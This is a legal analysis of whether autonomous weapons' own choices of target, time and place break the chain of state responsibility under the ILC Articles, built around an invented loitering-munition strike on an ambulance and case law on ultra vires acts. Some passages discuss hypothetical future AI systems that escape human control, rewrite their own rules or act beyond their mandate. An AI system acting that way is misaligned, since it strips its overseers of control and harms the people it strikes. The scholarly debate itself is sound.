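# Can an autonomous system's own decisions about when and where to act break the chain of state responsibility?

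## What does it mean for a state to answer for an autonomous system?

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes to others. It applies mainly between governments. If a state breaks a treaty or a rule of customary law (unwritten law that binds all states because they follow it and accept it as law), other states can demand that it stop and repair the damage. The central text is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts.

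These ILC Articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) repeated that they reflect customary law "in many respects". The United Nations edition of the Articles includes a 2007 award in a dispute between two American companies and Mexico, in which the tribunal held that the Articles largely restate custom and in part develop the law beyond it.

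The Articles do not address autonomous machines. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, and armies already use several kinds. When such a weapon hits something it should not have hit, the state that launched it may reply that no soldier chose the target, time or place. Whether that reply has any legal force depends on exactly what the state is denying.

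### What the software settles for itself

A person activates an autonomous weapon, but something in its surroundings triggers the strike, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Before launch, people load a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. After launch, the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will trigger the attack, or precisely when and where.

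People therefore make many decisions in advance, based on assumptions about what the scene will look like later. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, add that several people along the chain of command make these decisions, starting at the design stage.

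"Decision" is a loose word for what the software does. The ICRC resists it because it holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The word is harmless enough as shorthand if it means only that the software determines something a person left open. How much a person leaves open varies a lot between weapons.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives on a target. In some models, an operator picks the target and the aircraft only navigates or keeps its lock, and the ICRC does not count those as autonomous weapons. Others search for a matching target on their own. With these, the operator may draw a search area and set a maximum flight time, but the software determines when and where the attack happens. It also determines how long the flight lasts, up to the maximum, because the flight ends when the aircraft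 dives. An aircraft that carries several munitions could strike, keep searching and strike again.

In automatic mode, an air-defence gun on a warship leaves much less to the software. Its radar tracks an incoming object, and the gun fires if the object's speed and course match those of a missile. The software picks when firing starts and how long it lasts, since a human would often be too slow. There is little doubt about where the gun will fire, because it protects one ship and the crew knows where that ship is. A crew member watches and can cancel, but has very little time to do so.

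Most current practice resembles the gun more than the roaming aircraft. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, and cites loitering munitions as part of the trend.

Decision-support software is different. It may sift drone footage and propose a list of targets, but a person approves each strike and so decides, at least formally, its target, time and place. If the officer has only a few seconds per target, the approval may mean little, which is one of the worries behind the demand for meaningful human control. Even so, an argument that depends on the absence of human approval does not apply here.

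A human last approves the use of a loitering munition when activating it, perhaps hours before it strikes. The ICRC therefore holds that each attack begins at activation, and that commanders must assess at that point the lawfulness of every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period the weapon operates. It acknowledges that others date the start of an attack differently.

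### The two elements of a wrongful act

Article 1 of the ILC Articles makes a state responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Under Article 2, a state commits such an act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches an international obligation binding on it at the time. In the case about the American embassy staff whom militants held hostage in Tehran, the ICJ first asked how far it could regard the acts as Iran's, then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

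Attribution is necessary because a state is a legal person that cannot act by itself. According to the commission's commentary, every act of a state must involve an act or omission by a person or group. Lawyers dispute what that requirement implies for a weapon that fires without a person pulling the trigger. Attribution is easy when soldiers have plainly acted, because armed forces are the standard example of a state organ, and the ICJ calls it a well-established rule that the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies this rule to armies that fight with the aid of AI, arguing that their operations are the state's and that the use of AI does not alter the two conditions.

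In the commentary, the commission also wrote that it is crucial for an event to be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. A human therefore need not carry out the harmful event itself, but the wording leaves open how close the connection must be.

A state is as responsible for its omissions as for its actions, which is important for weapons that run unattended. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid them. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim, not the user, sets them off. An international court has therefore already ruled on a state's responsibility for harm from a device that explodes at a moment nobody chose.

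### Primary rules, secondary rules and fault

International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out what a state must do, from secondary rules, which govern what follows when it does not. The duty not to attack civilians is a primary rule. The rule that an army's conduct counts as the state's is secondary, as is the duty to make reparation. The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, which apply to obligations set elsewhere, whether in an extradition treaty or in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

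A state can generally be responsible even if nobody meant any harm. The commentary explains that only the act of the state matters, "independently of any intention", unless the primary rule itself includes a mental element. Genocide is the standard exception, because the treaty defines it by the intent to destroy a group. Likewise, damage is necessary only if the primary rule requires it. A state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law and fails to do so is in breach, even if no other state can point to a loss.

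A state is not liable for every accident, because many primary rules themselves require something like fault. Due diligence duties, for example, oblige a state to take reasonable steps against harm. The ICJ held in 2025 that a state is not responsible under the duty to prevent significant environmental harm simply because the harm occurred; it must have failed to take the measures within its power. The IHL rule on proportionality, as Bo and colleagues explain, prohibits attacks in which the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so an attack that causes such harm unexpectedly does not breach it. They also report continuing disagreement over whether the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers mistaken attacks. If no primary rule forbids what happened, the state is not responsible under the Articles, however bad the result.

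State responsibility is separate from individual criminal liability and company liability. A war crimes trial concerns an individual, covers only certain serious violations of IHL, and requires proof of what that person intended or knew. State responsibility covers the breach of any IHL rule that binds the state. A single strike can give rise to both, and the state could still owe reparation even if a court acquitted every officer involved for lack of intent. Writers who worry about a "responsibility gap" for autonomous weapons usually mean that there may be no guilty individual. The manufacturer of a defective guidance system may have to pay under national law, but that does not settle whether the state that used the system broke an obligation to another state.

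### An ambulance across the border

An invented case can test the arguments. State A's army sends up an armed loitering aircraft to search an area near its border with State B for several hours. Officers have loaded a profile of military vehicles and set the search area and maximum flight time. Nobody selects a target. The software registers a match and the aircraft attacks, destroying an ambulance just across the border in State B.

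The story leaves out why this happened. The officers may have drawn the area carelessly, or the aircraft may have drifted, perhaps because someone was jamming its navigation signal. Or the ambulance may have looked very much like an army truck to the sensors. Each of these causes matters at some points in the legal analysis but not at others.

Several primary rules could apply at once. IHL gives medical units special protection, requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, and obliges them to take feasible precautions. Apart from IHL, State B can complain that a foreign armed force used violence on its territory without its consent, even if the aircraft hit only an empty field. Whether A and B are already at war affects which of these rules B can invoke. A defence that works under one rule, such as that the officers took all reasonable precautions, may fail under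 another.

### Which link is supposed to break?

State B can get a remedy only if the law connects five separate points in the chain of responsibility. A state that argues "the machine chose, not us" could be disputing any of them.

| Link | What State B must establish | How State A might invoke the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Some person or group did something, or failed to do something | Nobody chose this time and place, so nobody acted |
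| Attribution | The law treats that conduct as State A's | The aircraft did something nobody had ordered |
| Breach | The conduct violated an obligation binding on State A | A technical error is not a violation |
| Causation | The wrongful conduct caused the loss B claims for | The software's choice, and not the launch, destroyed the ambulance |
| Remedy | State A owes something that B can demand | No one can reconstruct what happened, so B's claim must fail |

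If State A wins on act, attribution or breach, it bears no responsibility for that conduct, but if it wins only on causation, it has still committed a wrongful act. In the 2025 opinion, the ICJ required a claimant seeking reparation for damage to show factual and legal causation. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a law firm's note on the opinion, likewise treats causation as unnecessary for responsibility but essential for reparation, and gives the test as a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. State A might therefore owe no reparation for the ambulance but still have to end any continuing breach and, if circumstances call for it, offer assurances that it will not do the same again.

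Causation can also matter earlier, when State B is establishing a breach. Some primary rules are breached only when a particular result occurs, and under those rules State B must connect the conduct to that result. The commentary leaves this to the interpretation of each obligation.

As the injured state, State B is the obvious state to bring the claim. Zigane argues that any other state may also invoke State A's responsibility, because the fundamental rules of IHL protect interests of the international community as a whole. If State A avoids a remedy only because there is not enough evidence or no court has jurisdiction, it remains legally responsible but does not pay.

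State B can also choose where its chain starts. The launch is the natural place, but the officers' choice of target profile and a supervisor's failure to recall the aircraft are also human conduct. Bo and colleagues stress that state responsibility extends to the development of a weapon. For instance, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon, and a state that skips the review is in breach before the weapon is used. Even if the software's choice broke the connection between the launch and the explosion, that would not excuse the missing review, although State B would still have to show that the missing review led to the loss of its ambulance.

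## Is there an act of the state if no person chose the time and place?

State A would benefit most from showing that nobody acted. There would then be nothing to attribute to it, and State B's claim would fail before breach or loss was considered.

### The case for saying that nobody acted

The argument starts from the commentary's requirement that an act of the state involve human conduct. The commission based this on a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, that states can act only through "their agents and representatives". The Articles mention entities and groups as well as individuals, but these also consist of people, and nothing in the text suggests that an aircraft would count as any of the three.

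State A can use this to argue that the strike was not an act at all. Its officers loaded a profile, drew an area and launched the aircraft, and it can admit that all of this was its own conduct. But State B is complaining about an attack on an ambulance, and no officer decided to attack one or knew it was there. The aircraft struck because sensor data matched a template, perhaps hours after anyone last touched the controls. On this view, the strike is an event that followed from human conduct, much as a rockfall may follow from years of artillery practice on a hillside.

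The rules on state organs identify whose conduct counts as the state's, and they apply only once there is some human conduct. Pointing out that soldiers are organs of the state therefore doesn't answer the question. Zigane is right that the hostilities an army conducts with the aid of AI are the state's, but that presupposes that the army carried out the strike. Bérénice Boutin, a scholar of international law who published an article on state responsibility for military AI in 2023, raises this point against colleagues who find attribution straightforward.

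State A can also point out that international law has no general rule making states responsible for harm caused by their objects. As Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, such rules exist only in particular fields, including space objects and hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. States are evidently able to write such rules, but they have not written one for weapons.

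Few scholars fully accept this argument. Pacholska mentions some who hold that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it has direct and effective control over it, and others who hold the opposite, often without working through the rules in detail. The argument is weak because the commentary requires only some human action or omission and an event "sufficiently connected" to it, not that a person choose the moment. With so much human conduct surrounding the ambulance, State A has to argue that all of it was too remote, which is much harder than arguing that nobody acted.

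### Organs and omissions

Article 4 of the ILC Articles makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank and whether it belongs to the central government or a region. An organ includes any person or entity that has that status under the state's own law. A conscript's typing in the coordinates is therefore as much an act of the state as a minister's approval of the purchase, and under Article 7 this holds even if the conscript disobeyed an order.

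IHL has its own version of the rule in Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts "committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The wording goes back to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reads Article 91 as reinforcing Article 4. Article 91 may widen the range of soldiers' acts for which a state is responsible, but it still concerns acts by persons, so it does not refute State A's argument.

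The breadth of Article 4 also helps State B, which can attribute the conduct to State A without working out which department was at fault. Bo and colleagues explain that, with an autonomous weapon, a commander's ability to obey the law depends heavily on what other people decided earlier, and it can be difficult to find where somebody failed. In a national court, the procurement ministry and the army might be separate legal persons, each blaming the other, but international law treats the state as a unit. State B still has to show that something in State A's conduct broke a rule.

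A state can also be responsible for failing to act. According to the commentary, at least as many cases have been based on omissions as on positive acts. In the Tehran hostages case, the ICJ based Iran's responsibility on the "inaction" of authorities who failed to take plainly necessary steps. Sometimes the wrong combines an act and an omission, and the commission's example involves an unattended weapon. Under a 1907 convention on automatic contact mines, a neutral state is responsible if it lays mines off its coast without notifying the other parties. This rule applies even though nobody on the neutral side chooses which ship will touch a mine, or when.

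A failure to act is wrongful only if there was a duty to act, and usually only if someone could have done so. If a supervisor in State A saw the ambulance on a screen and had time to recall the aircraft, the failure to recall it is State A's conduct. If nobody was watching, or the radio link had dropped, the relevant omission is an earlier one, by the people who launched the aircraft without a reliable way to recall it or anything to stop it at the border. State A may be right to reply that the law did not require those safeguards, but that reply concedes that there was conduct and disputes only whether it was a breach.

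### The weapon as a tool

Gaeta argues that an autonomous weapon, however capable, is only a tool of the person who uses it. Under IHL it is a means of warfare, like any other weapon, and people carry out attacks whatever means they choose. Even when the weapon hits something its users did not intend to hit, which the US Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", the attack is still attributable to them, and to the state if they belong to its armed forces.

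The answer depends on how the act is described. Gaeta describes it for war crimes, whose legal definitions treat directing an attack as the act and the civilian character of its target as a circumstance. A malfunction can change the circumstance, and may also mean that the user lacked the intent a criminal court would look for, but the attack is still someone's act. In the law of state responsibility, where intent matters only if the particular rule requires it, the same description gives State A very little basis for denying that it acted. Its army attacked, and what the army hit bears on whether there was a breach.

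Gaeta also relies on the fact that the rules on prohibited attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly. By contrast, the law of the sea obliges states to *require the master of a ship* to help people in distress, and the main treaty on safety at sea also addresses the master. Lawyers are therefore debating whether these duties apply to an autonomous ship with no master on board. Removing the human might take the situation outside those rules. The rule against attacking ambulances would still apply, because it binds the warring state itself, whatever weapon the state uses.

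Pacholska reaches much the same result under present law, but focuses on the person IHL holds to the rules, who is whoever plans or decides upon the attack. In an invented example, a gun system that can fire at people guards State Alpha's base near the front line. The software flags anyone near the base who carries a weapon and seems hostile, for instance by ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. One evening an armed group attacks a village a few kilometres away, and villagers flee towards the base through the fields, carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

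Pacholska gives the story two endings. In one, the commander asks the sentries to look, they also judge the group hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without waiting for confirmation.

On Pacholska's analysis, Alpha is not responsible in the ending with a human decision, as long as no further precautions were feasible. Alpha has certainly acted, but Pacholska considers it defensible that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the principle of distinction. Alpha is responsible in the ending without a human decision, and leaving the timing to the machine contributed to the breach. Alpha did not do everything practicable to verify the target, and the commander acted wrongfully by putting such a system into use.

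The example is open to question because the sentries misjudged the villagers too, so their check did no good, and a better sensor might verify a target more reliably than a tired soldier at night. Pacholska's result also depends on the assumption that the law required the extra human check, and how much human involvement IHL requires is unsettled. Still, it shows that there is conduct to examine under the law even when no person is present at the moment of firing.

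Gaeta would say that State A attacked the ambulance. Pacholska would say that State A's officers fielded the aircraft, and would ask whether they could foresee that it would engage only lawful targets. Both would attribute the act to State A, but State B would have more to prove on Pacholska's account because the wrong would lie in the decision to use the weapon.

### Boutin's search for human influence

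Boutin accepts the commentary's requirement of human conduct and adds that this conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. An operator who sits at a console without any real ability to affect what happens may therefore supply no relevant conduct. But others, such as commanders, planners, developers and buyers, will have made choices that mattered more. Boutin gives the example of an official who adopts a system without checking its reliability.

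Some software only helps a soldier see, for instance by picking out objects in a scene that the soldier can also see directly. The soldier is in control, and what the soldier does with the weapon is the state's act.

When an air-defence system runs in automatic mode, the operator has little time to abort and little information on which to decide. Boutin therefore regards the operator's override as practically meaningless and focuses on the people who decided to deploy the system and set the limits within which it fires. Their decisions contributed to the result, and their conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4.

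When software recommends targets, it can be unclear whether a person chose them. The operator can refuse a recommendation, but the software processes more data, and faster, than anyone can check, and people tend to accept what it proposes. If the operator exercised real judgement, the operator's decision is a sufficient basis for attribution. If not, Boutin considers it safer to base attribution on the decision to adopt and use the software, since the people who made that decision had the opportunity to ask about the software's limitations.

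Boutin's remaining case is speculative and concerns future AI that develops beyond human control and that people have come to regard as independent, perhaps even sentient. The connection between such a system and any human conduct might be too weak to attribute its acts to the state. A court could perhaps treat the system as acting under the state's direction or control, by analogy with the private persons covered by Article 8. Boutin is uneasy about this because it implies that machines are agents in their own right, and would prefer to keep people in the chain of responsibility.

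The loitering aircraft belongs in the same category as the air-defence system, because it runs by itself after activation. It roams, so the officers' settings determine less of what happens than the settings of a gun that protects one ship. This does not help State A much, because people also chose the wide search area and long flight time, and under Boutin's approach State B should examine those choices. Boutin concludes more generally that there is no responsibility gap for states.

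Boutin offers a way to attribute the conduct of a fully autonomous system that goes beyond its mandate, and explains why that approach is unattractive. Critics have not always acknowledged this. In *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Rohit Gupta writes that Boutin "absolves the state" in such cases.

Gaeta has a better objection. Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy air defence systems or recommendation software is connected closely enough to the harm. Somebody will also decide to deploy the more advanced machine, and Gaeta sees no reason why that decision should not be a sufficient link too. If causation is that loose, requiring it could make a difference only for omissions, never where a person has positively acted.

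Gaeta also argues that causation has no place in attribution. Roberto Ago, the special rapporteur whose reports shaped the commission's rules, described attribution as a "normative" operation unrelated to natural causality. A legal rule attributes an officer's act to the state because the officer was performing a state function. The commission adopted this view in its commentary.

The history is right, but Ago was explaining what ties the officer to the state, while Boutin is worried about what ties the officer's launch to the burning ambulance. The commission evidently expected some tie there as well, since it wrote that the event must be sufficiently connected to state conduct. Gaeta avoids the difficulty by describing the act broadly, as an attack, which includes whatever the weapon hits. Boutin describes it more narrowly, as deploying, approving or buying, and then has to connect it to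 the result. The Articles do not settle which description is correct, and Bo and colleagues observe that the law of state responsibility does not define the type of human conduct it requires.

For weapons, the broad description seems better. IHL rules are mostly about attacks, and it would be odd if an army could launch an attack and then disown the part that went wrong. It is less obvious that a single activation can cover everything done by a system that runs for weeks and changes how it works, and some lawyers want a different rule for such systems.

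### The machine as the state's agent

Pacholska proposes a rule for attributing an autonomous weapon's actions to a state, explicitly as a suggestion for future law. It would apply only to weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework and whose attacks nobody can call off. No such weapon exists. Pacholska would treat one as an agent of the state, much like a state organ, and attribute its actions directly to the state that fielded it.

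There is some legal material on this, but not much. The word "agent" does not appear in the ILC Articles, but the commentary often uses the phrase "organs or agents". In 1949 the ICJ defined the agents of the United Nations very widely, ending its definition with "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska acknowledges that the court had humans in mind, but sees nothing in the definition that prevents extending it to objects. The word "person" looks like an obstacle, though, and extending the definition without addressing that word is closer to making a new rule than to interpreting the existing one.

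Pacholska wants the change out of fairness to commanders. On this argument, if the state's responsibility depends on a commander having acted wrongfully, the commander has to face disciplinary or criminal proceedings, even when the weapon passed its legal review, was too complex to understand fully and failed in conditions like those it was tested in. That would be unfair, but State B's claim against State A does not put anyone on trial. State responsibility is collective, as Bo and colleagues stress, and a tribunal can find that an army's procedures were inadequate without finding that the officer who followed them committed an offence. The existing rules can therefore meet much of Pacholska's concern without making the aircraft an agent.

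Jaemin Lee, a Korean international lawyer who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2022), goes further. In Gupta's account, Lee considers the matter unsettled until the nature of AI is finally determined. A system might one day escape human control so far that it calls for legal personality, and it would then be problematic to hold its creator or owner responsible for actions they neither knew of nor controlled. Lee also suggests a way to keep the state responsible. Article 4 looks to a state's internal law to identify its organs, and the words "organ" and "entity" might be broad enough to include an AI system to which the state has delegated authority.

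In the Verfassungsblog essay, Gupta replies that organs are human, and that the references to organs, entities and groups all serve to identify the people behind the conduct. The commission completed the Articles in 2001 and drew on practice from a time when autonomous AI was science fiction. Gupta also objects that Pacholska and others who favour the agent proposal offer no legal basis for it except that it is useful and nothing forbids it. Article 7 does not help either, since the commander is the only person who can exceed instructions under it.

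Gupta's reply is hard to fault as a reading of the present Articles. It also fits the purpose of Article 4's reference to internal law, which is to let states that organise their governments differently say which offices and bodies are theirs. If a parliament could make a loitering munition an organ by statute, a state with the same aircraft but no such statute would, oddly, be in a different legal position. Lawyers might avoid this by treating some machines as organs in fact, as they do with certain people who lack official status, but that too would be new law.

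Gupta would rely on duties of prevention to deal with a future rogue system. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and it must ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not harm them. If it fails to restrain the system, that failure is its own conduct. Gupta concedes that a state can plead that it made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. Gupta also concedes that the established rule on cross-border harm is largely limited to physical consequences.

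Relying on a duty of prevention has a more basic drawback for State B. Such duties are well suited to harm caused by someone other than the state, such as a company or an armed group, but the aircraft belonged to State A's own army. If State B accepted that it could complain only of poor supervision, it would be holding a government that sends a weapon across the border to a lower standard than the law ordinarily applies to a government whose soldiers fire a shell.

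### What State B can complain of

Establishing an act helps State B only if some rule prohibits that act. State B could point to several pieces of conduct in the ambulance case, and different obligations apply to each.

| Conduct State B relies on | Obligation it might breach | State A's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the aircraft with this profile, area and flight time | Take feasible precautions; do not launch indiscriminate attacks | The officers did what was feasible with what they knew |
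| Failing to limit, watch or recall it | Take precautions, including calling off an attack on a target that turns out to be protected | Nobody could have known or intervened in time |
| The strike on the ambulance | Do not attack medical units; do not use force in State B without its consent | The strike was nobody's act, or it was an innocent mistake |

A complaint about activation depends heavily on the settings. Gaeta writes that a weapon whose targeting is highly unpredictable may be indiscriminate, and so prohibited, but accepts that this depends on how an army uses it. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful by nature if it is used only in places and at times known to be free of civilians. Because State A's officers left the exact place and moment to the software, the legality of activating it depends mostly on the area and duration they chose. Several hours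 over a border district with ambulances on the roads would be much harder to defend than twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea.

If the officers carelessly drew a search area that lay partly inside State B, the theory hardly matters. They sent an armed aircraft into another country, and the launch was both State A's act and the source of the wrong, even though the software chose the point within that area.

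The question is harder if the officers drew the area well inside State A and the aircraft drifted across the border after jamming cut off its navigation signal. If the launch is the only relevant act, it may have been proper, and State B has to find some other failing, such as the decision to field an aircraft that keeps searching for targets when it can no longer determine its position. Under Boutin's approach, State B would naturally look to the people who made that decision. Under Gaeta's, it can begin with the strike, because unintended engagements in the course of an attack are attributable to the state "whatever their cause". State A may then have a defence, but it cannot deny that the strike was its act.

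If the ambulance's sensor readings resembled those of an army truck, State B will want to know who approved such a crude profile and whether anyone tested it against civilian vehicles. Attribution is again easy, but the states will dispute whether the error breached a rule. Supporters of the tool view disagree on this. Gaeta thinks that many violations, including an attack on protected property, are still violations when they result from an honest and reasonable mistake, while Pacholska leans towards the view that such a mistake does not breach the principle of distinction.

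Under the agent proposal, the aircraft's own strike would be the state's conduct, so State B would not have to find a flawed human decision. But the proposal could make other rules harder to apply, such as proportionality, which depends on what the attacker expects. It is unclear what it would mean for an aircraft to expect anything. If the officers are the attackers, a tribunal can examine what they expected when they activated the aircraft. Lawyers who treated the aircraft as the attacker would have to decide whose expectations to use, and the sensible choice would probably be the officers'.

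Gaeta, Boutin and Pacholska all conclude that an attack by the weapons armies have now would be an act of State A. Gupta also thinks the present rules are sufficient for today's systems. Their disagreements would begin to affect the outcome if a machine had rewritten its own instructions so thoroughly that the original settings explained little of what it did. Gaeta would still attribute the attack to the state that deployed the machine. Boutin would doubt the human link and, with misgivings, consider treating the machine itself as acting for the state. Pacholska would rely on the commander's decision to field the machine until states accepted the new rule.

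None of the theories comfortably fits a less exotic case, in which a software fault launches the aircraft from its rack at night and it finds the ambulance by itself. Gaeta's argument is about systems that people deploy, and nobody deployed this one. Pacholska's proposal would not cover the case either, because the aircraft has never altered its own rules. State B would have to rely on omission instead, by showing that somebody in State A's forces failed to store, test or disarm the aircraft as the law required.

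## Does it matter that the system did something nobody ordered?

State A could accept that the strike was its act but still argue that it was contrary to orders. Its officers set an area and a maximum flight time, and the aircraft hit the ambulance outside that area, or an hour after it should have come down. Governments have made the same argument about disobedient soldiers, and international tribunals have been rejecting it for about a century.

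### Article 7 and the reasons for it

Under Article 7 of the ILC Articles, the conduct of a state organ acting in its official capacity counts as the state's, even if the organ exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions. Lawyers call such conduct *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the actor's powers. The same rule covers people and bodies outside the government that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary in the United Nations edition adds that the rule applies even if the official obviously overstepped or other parts of the government have disowned the act.

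If there were no orders, State B can rely on Article 4 alone, which attributes an organ's conduct to the state whether or not anyone ordered it. A sentry on duty who fires without instructions either way has therefore acted for the state. Article 7 covers the harder case, in which someone ordered the opposite.

The rule exists mainly because a state writes its own orders. If a state could disown its officials' conduct by pointing to their instructions, it could forbid every violation in a standing order and never be responsible for one. That would get round the principle in Article 3 that internal law does not determine whether a state's conduct is internationally wrongful.

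Governments took time to agree on this. In 1885 the American secretary of state maintained that a government was not liable for agents who acted outside both their real and their apparent authority. In 1898 Italy, in a dispute with Peru, asked Britain and Spain for their views. Britain replied that governments should always be responsible for what their agents do by virtue of their official capacity. Spain added that in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. By the time of a codification conference at The Hague in 1930, most governments that answered a questionnaire favoured the broad rule.

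Members of the International Law Commission gave further reasons while debating a draft of the article, as recorded in the *Summary record of the 1304th meeting* (1975). Paul Reuter argued that any other rule would imply that a state cannot violate international law, because every violation would be somebody else's act. Mohammed Bedjaoui developed the Spanish point, arguing that a claimant would face an impossible task if it had to prove that an official acted on instructions, since the evidence lies with the other government. Richard Kearney stressed that armed forces and police can do damage because the state gives them the means. He had in mind a naval captain who shelled a place in a neutral country entirely on his own initiative, and wanted to be sure that the captain's state could not call the shelling alien to his functions.

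Kearney was worried about the draft's exception for conduct wholly foreign to an organ's functions or manifestly beyond its competence. Nikolai Ushakov objected that a head of state might order an invasion without the constitutional power to do so, and the exception would then excuse the aggressor. The final Article 7 has no such exception. State A therefore has no better argument when a machine does something wildly different from its mission than when it strays slightly.

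### Soldiers who did the opposite

The leading early case is *Thomas H. Youmans (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), decided by the General Claims Commission, which the US and Mexico had set up to settle claims by each country's citizens against the other. In 1880, in the Mexican town of Angangueo, an American engineer's quarrel with a labourer over about twelve cents in wages turned into a riot. A mob of about a thousand people besieged three Americans in a house. The mayor ordered a lieutenant to take troops there and stop the attack. When the troops arrived, they opened fire on the house instead and killed one of the Americans. The mob set the roof alight, and soldiers and rioters killed the other two as they came out.

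Mexico argued that it should not be responsible for ten soldiers and an officer who had violated an order to protect the Americans. The claims commission rejected this because the soldiers had been on duty, with their commanding officer present, and so had not acted as private persons. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or injure people always disobey some superior's rule, so no state would ever be liable for such misdeeds if disobedience made them personal acts. The commission did not know whose weapons had killed the Americans, but held that the soldiers' participation was enough to make Mexico liable. It awarded Youmans's son $20,000.

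The commentary treats the French-Mexican Mixed Claims Commission's *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1929) as the definitive statement of the rule. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a French national. When that failed, they took him to a barracks and shot him. This was clearly not part of their job, but the Commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means the state had given them because of that status. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

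Human rights courts took the same approach. Armed men seized Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, in Tegucigalpa in 1981, and he was never seen again. In *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority, as part of a practice of disappearances that Honduran officials carried out or tolerated. It held that a state is responsible for its agents' official acts even when they exceed their authority or break national law. In a 2003 case about a Sri Lankan army officer who had abducted a man, the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered it irrelevant that the officer's superiors didn't know about the abduction.

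The ICJ applied the rule to a whole army in *Armed Activities* (2005), a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought over Uganda's military intervention on its territory. Ugandan soldiers had killed and tortured civilians and looted natural resources. Uganda argued that the soldiers who looted had acted privately and against orders. The ICJ found no proof of a government policy of plunder, but it held Uganda responsible for the looting. It reasoned that the soldiers' conduct was attributable to Uganda because of their military status and function, even if they had acted against instructions.

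### When an official acts privately

Article 7 applies only if the person was acting in an official capacity. A state is not usually responsible when a soldier kills a neighbour in a quarrel at home. According to the commentary, the test is whether the official was purportedly or apparently carrying out official functions, which can be hard to determine.

In *Mallén* (1927), the claims commission that decided *Youmans* had to separate private from official acts within a single feud. A deputy constable in El Paso, Texas, had a grudge against the Mexican consul and attacked him twice. The first time, he hit the consul in the street, which the commission treated as the act of a private individual who happened to be an official. The second time, he beat the consul on a streetcar and then took him to jail. The commission held the US responsible for the second attack because the constable had shown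 his badge and could not have jailed anyone except as a police officer, although his motive was presumably the same.

Using the state's equipment does not always make an act official. In *Yeager* (1987), an agent of Iran Air, which the Iranian government controlled, demanded extra money before letting a passenger with a confirmed ticket board. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held that the agent had acted privately, and remarked that private acts remain private even when an organ uses means the state has provided. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with *Caire*, where the officers were also after money and also used what the state had given them. The difference seems to be that the officers used military power to hold and kill their victim, whereas the airline employee only took advantage of a position at a counter.

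A stricter rule may apply to armed forces. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, like Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 before it, covers "all acts" of a warring state's soldiers, and neither mentions official capacity. Reuter thought in 1975 that this took soldiers' acts outside the traditional rules, since a state could be responsible even for conduct unrelated to military operations. The commission's more cautious commentary cites Article 91 only to confirm that disobedience is no excuse.

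The ICJ relied on both provisions in *Armed Activities* and regarded the rule as customary. It did not have to decide whether "all acts" includes those of a soldier on leave at home, because the case concerned troops deployed abroad. The wider reading would help State B if a soldier had misused the aircraft out of private malice. But the rule applies only to violations of the law of war, so it does not cover every complaint State B might make about its territory.

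### From the soldier to the machine

The wording of Article 7 covers a machine directly only if the machine is itself an organ, person or entity, and few lawyers accept that present weapons are. If the aircraft is a tool, the rule covers the people who misuse it, such as an officer who launches it without permission, sets a larger operating area than headquarters approved or switches off the function that turns it back at the border. Pacholska applies the rule to a commander who fields a fully autonomous weapon, and concludes that the decision to use it is attributable to the state even if the commander had no authority to make it.

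State A will prefer a version of the facts in which every officer followed orders and only the aircraft departed from its settings. Article 7 would then not apply, because nobody exceeded their authority. But this does not help State A, because Article 7 only prevents a state from using excess of authority as an excuse. The launch is still an ordinary act of the armed forces under Article 4, and State A has not identified a rule that lets it disown the consequences because it configured the aircraft to behave differently.

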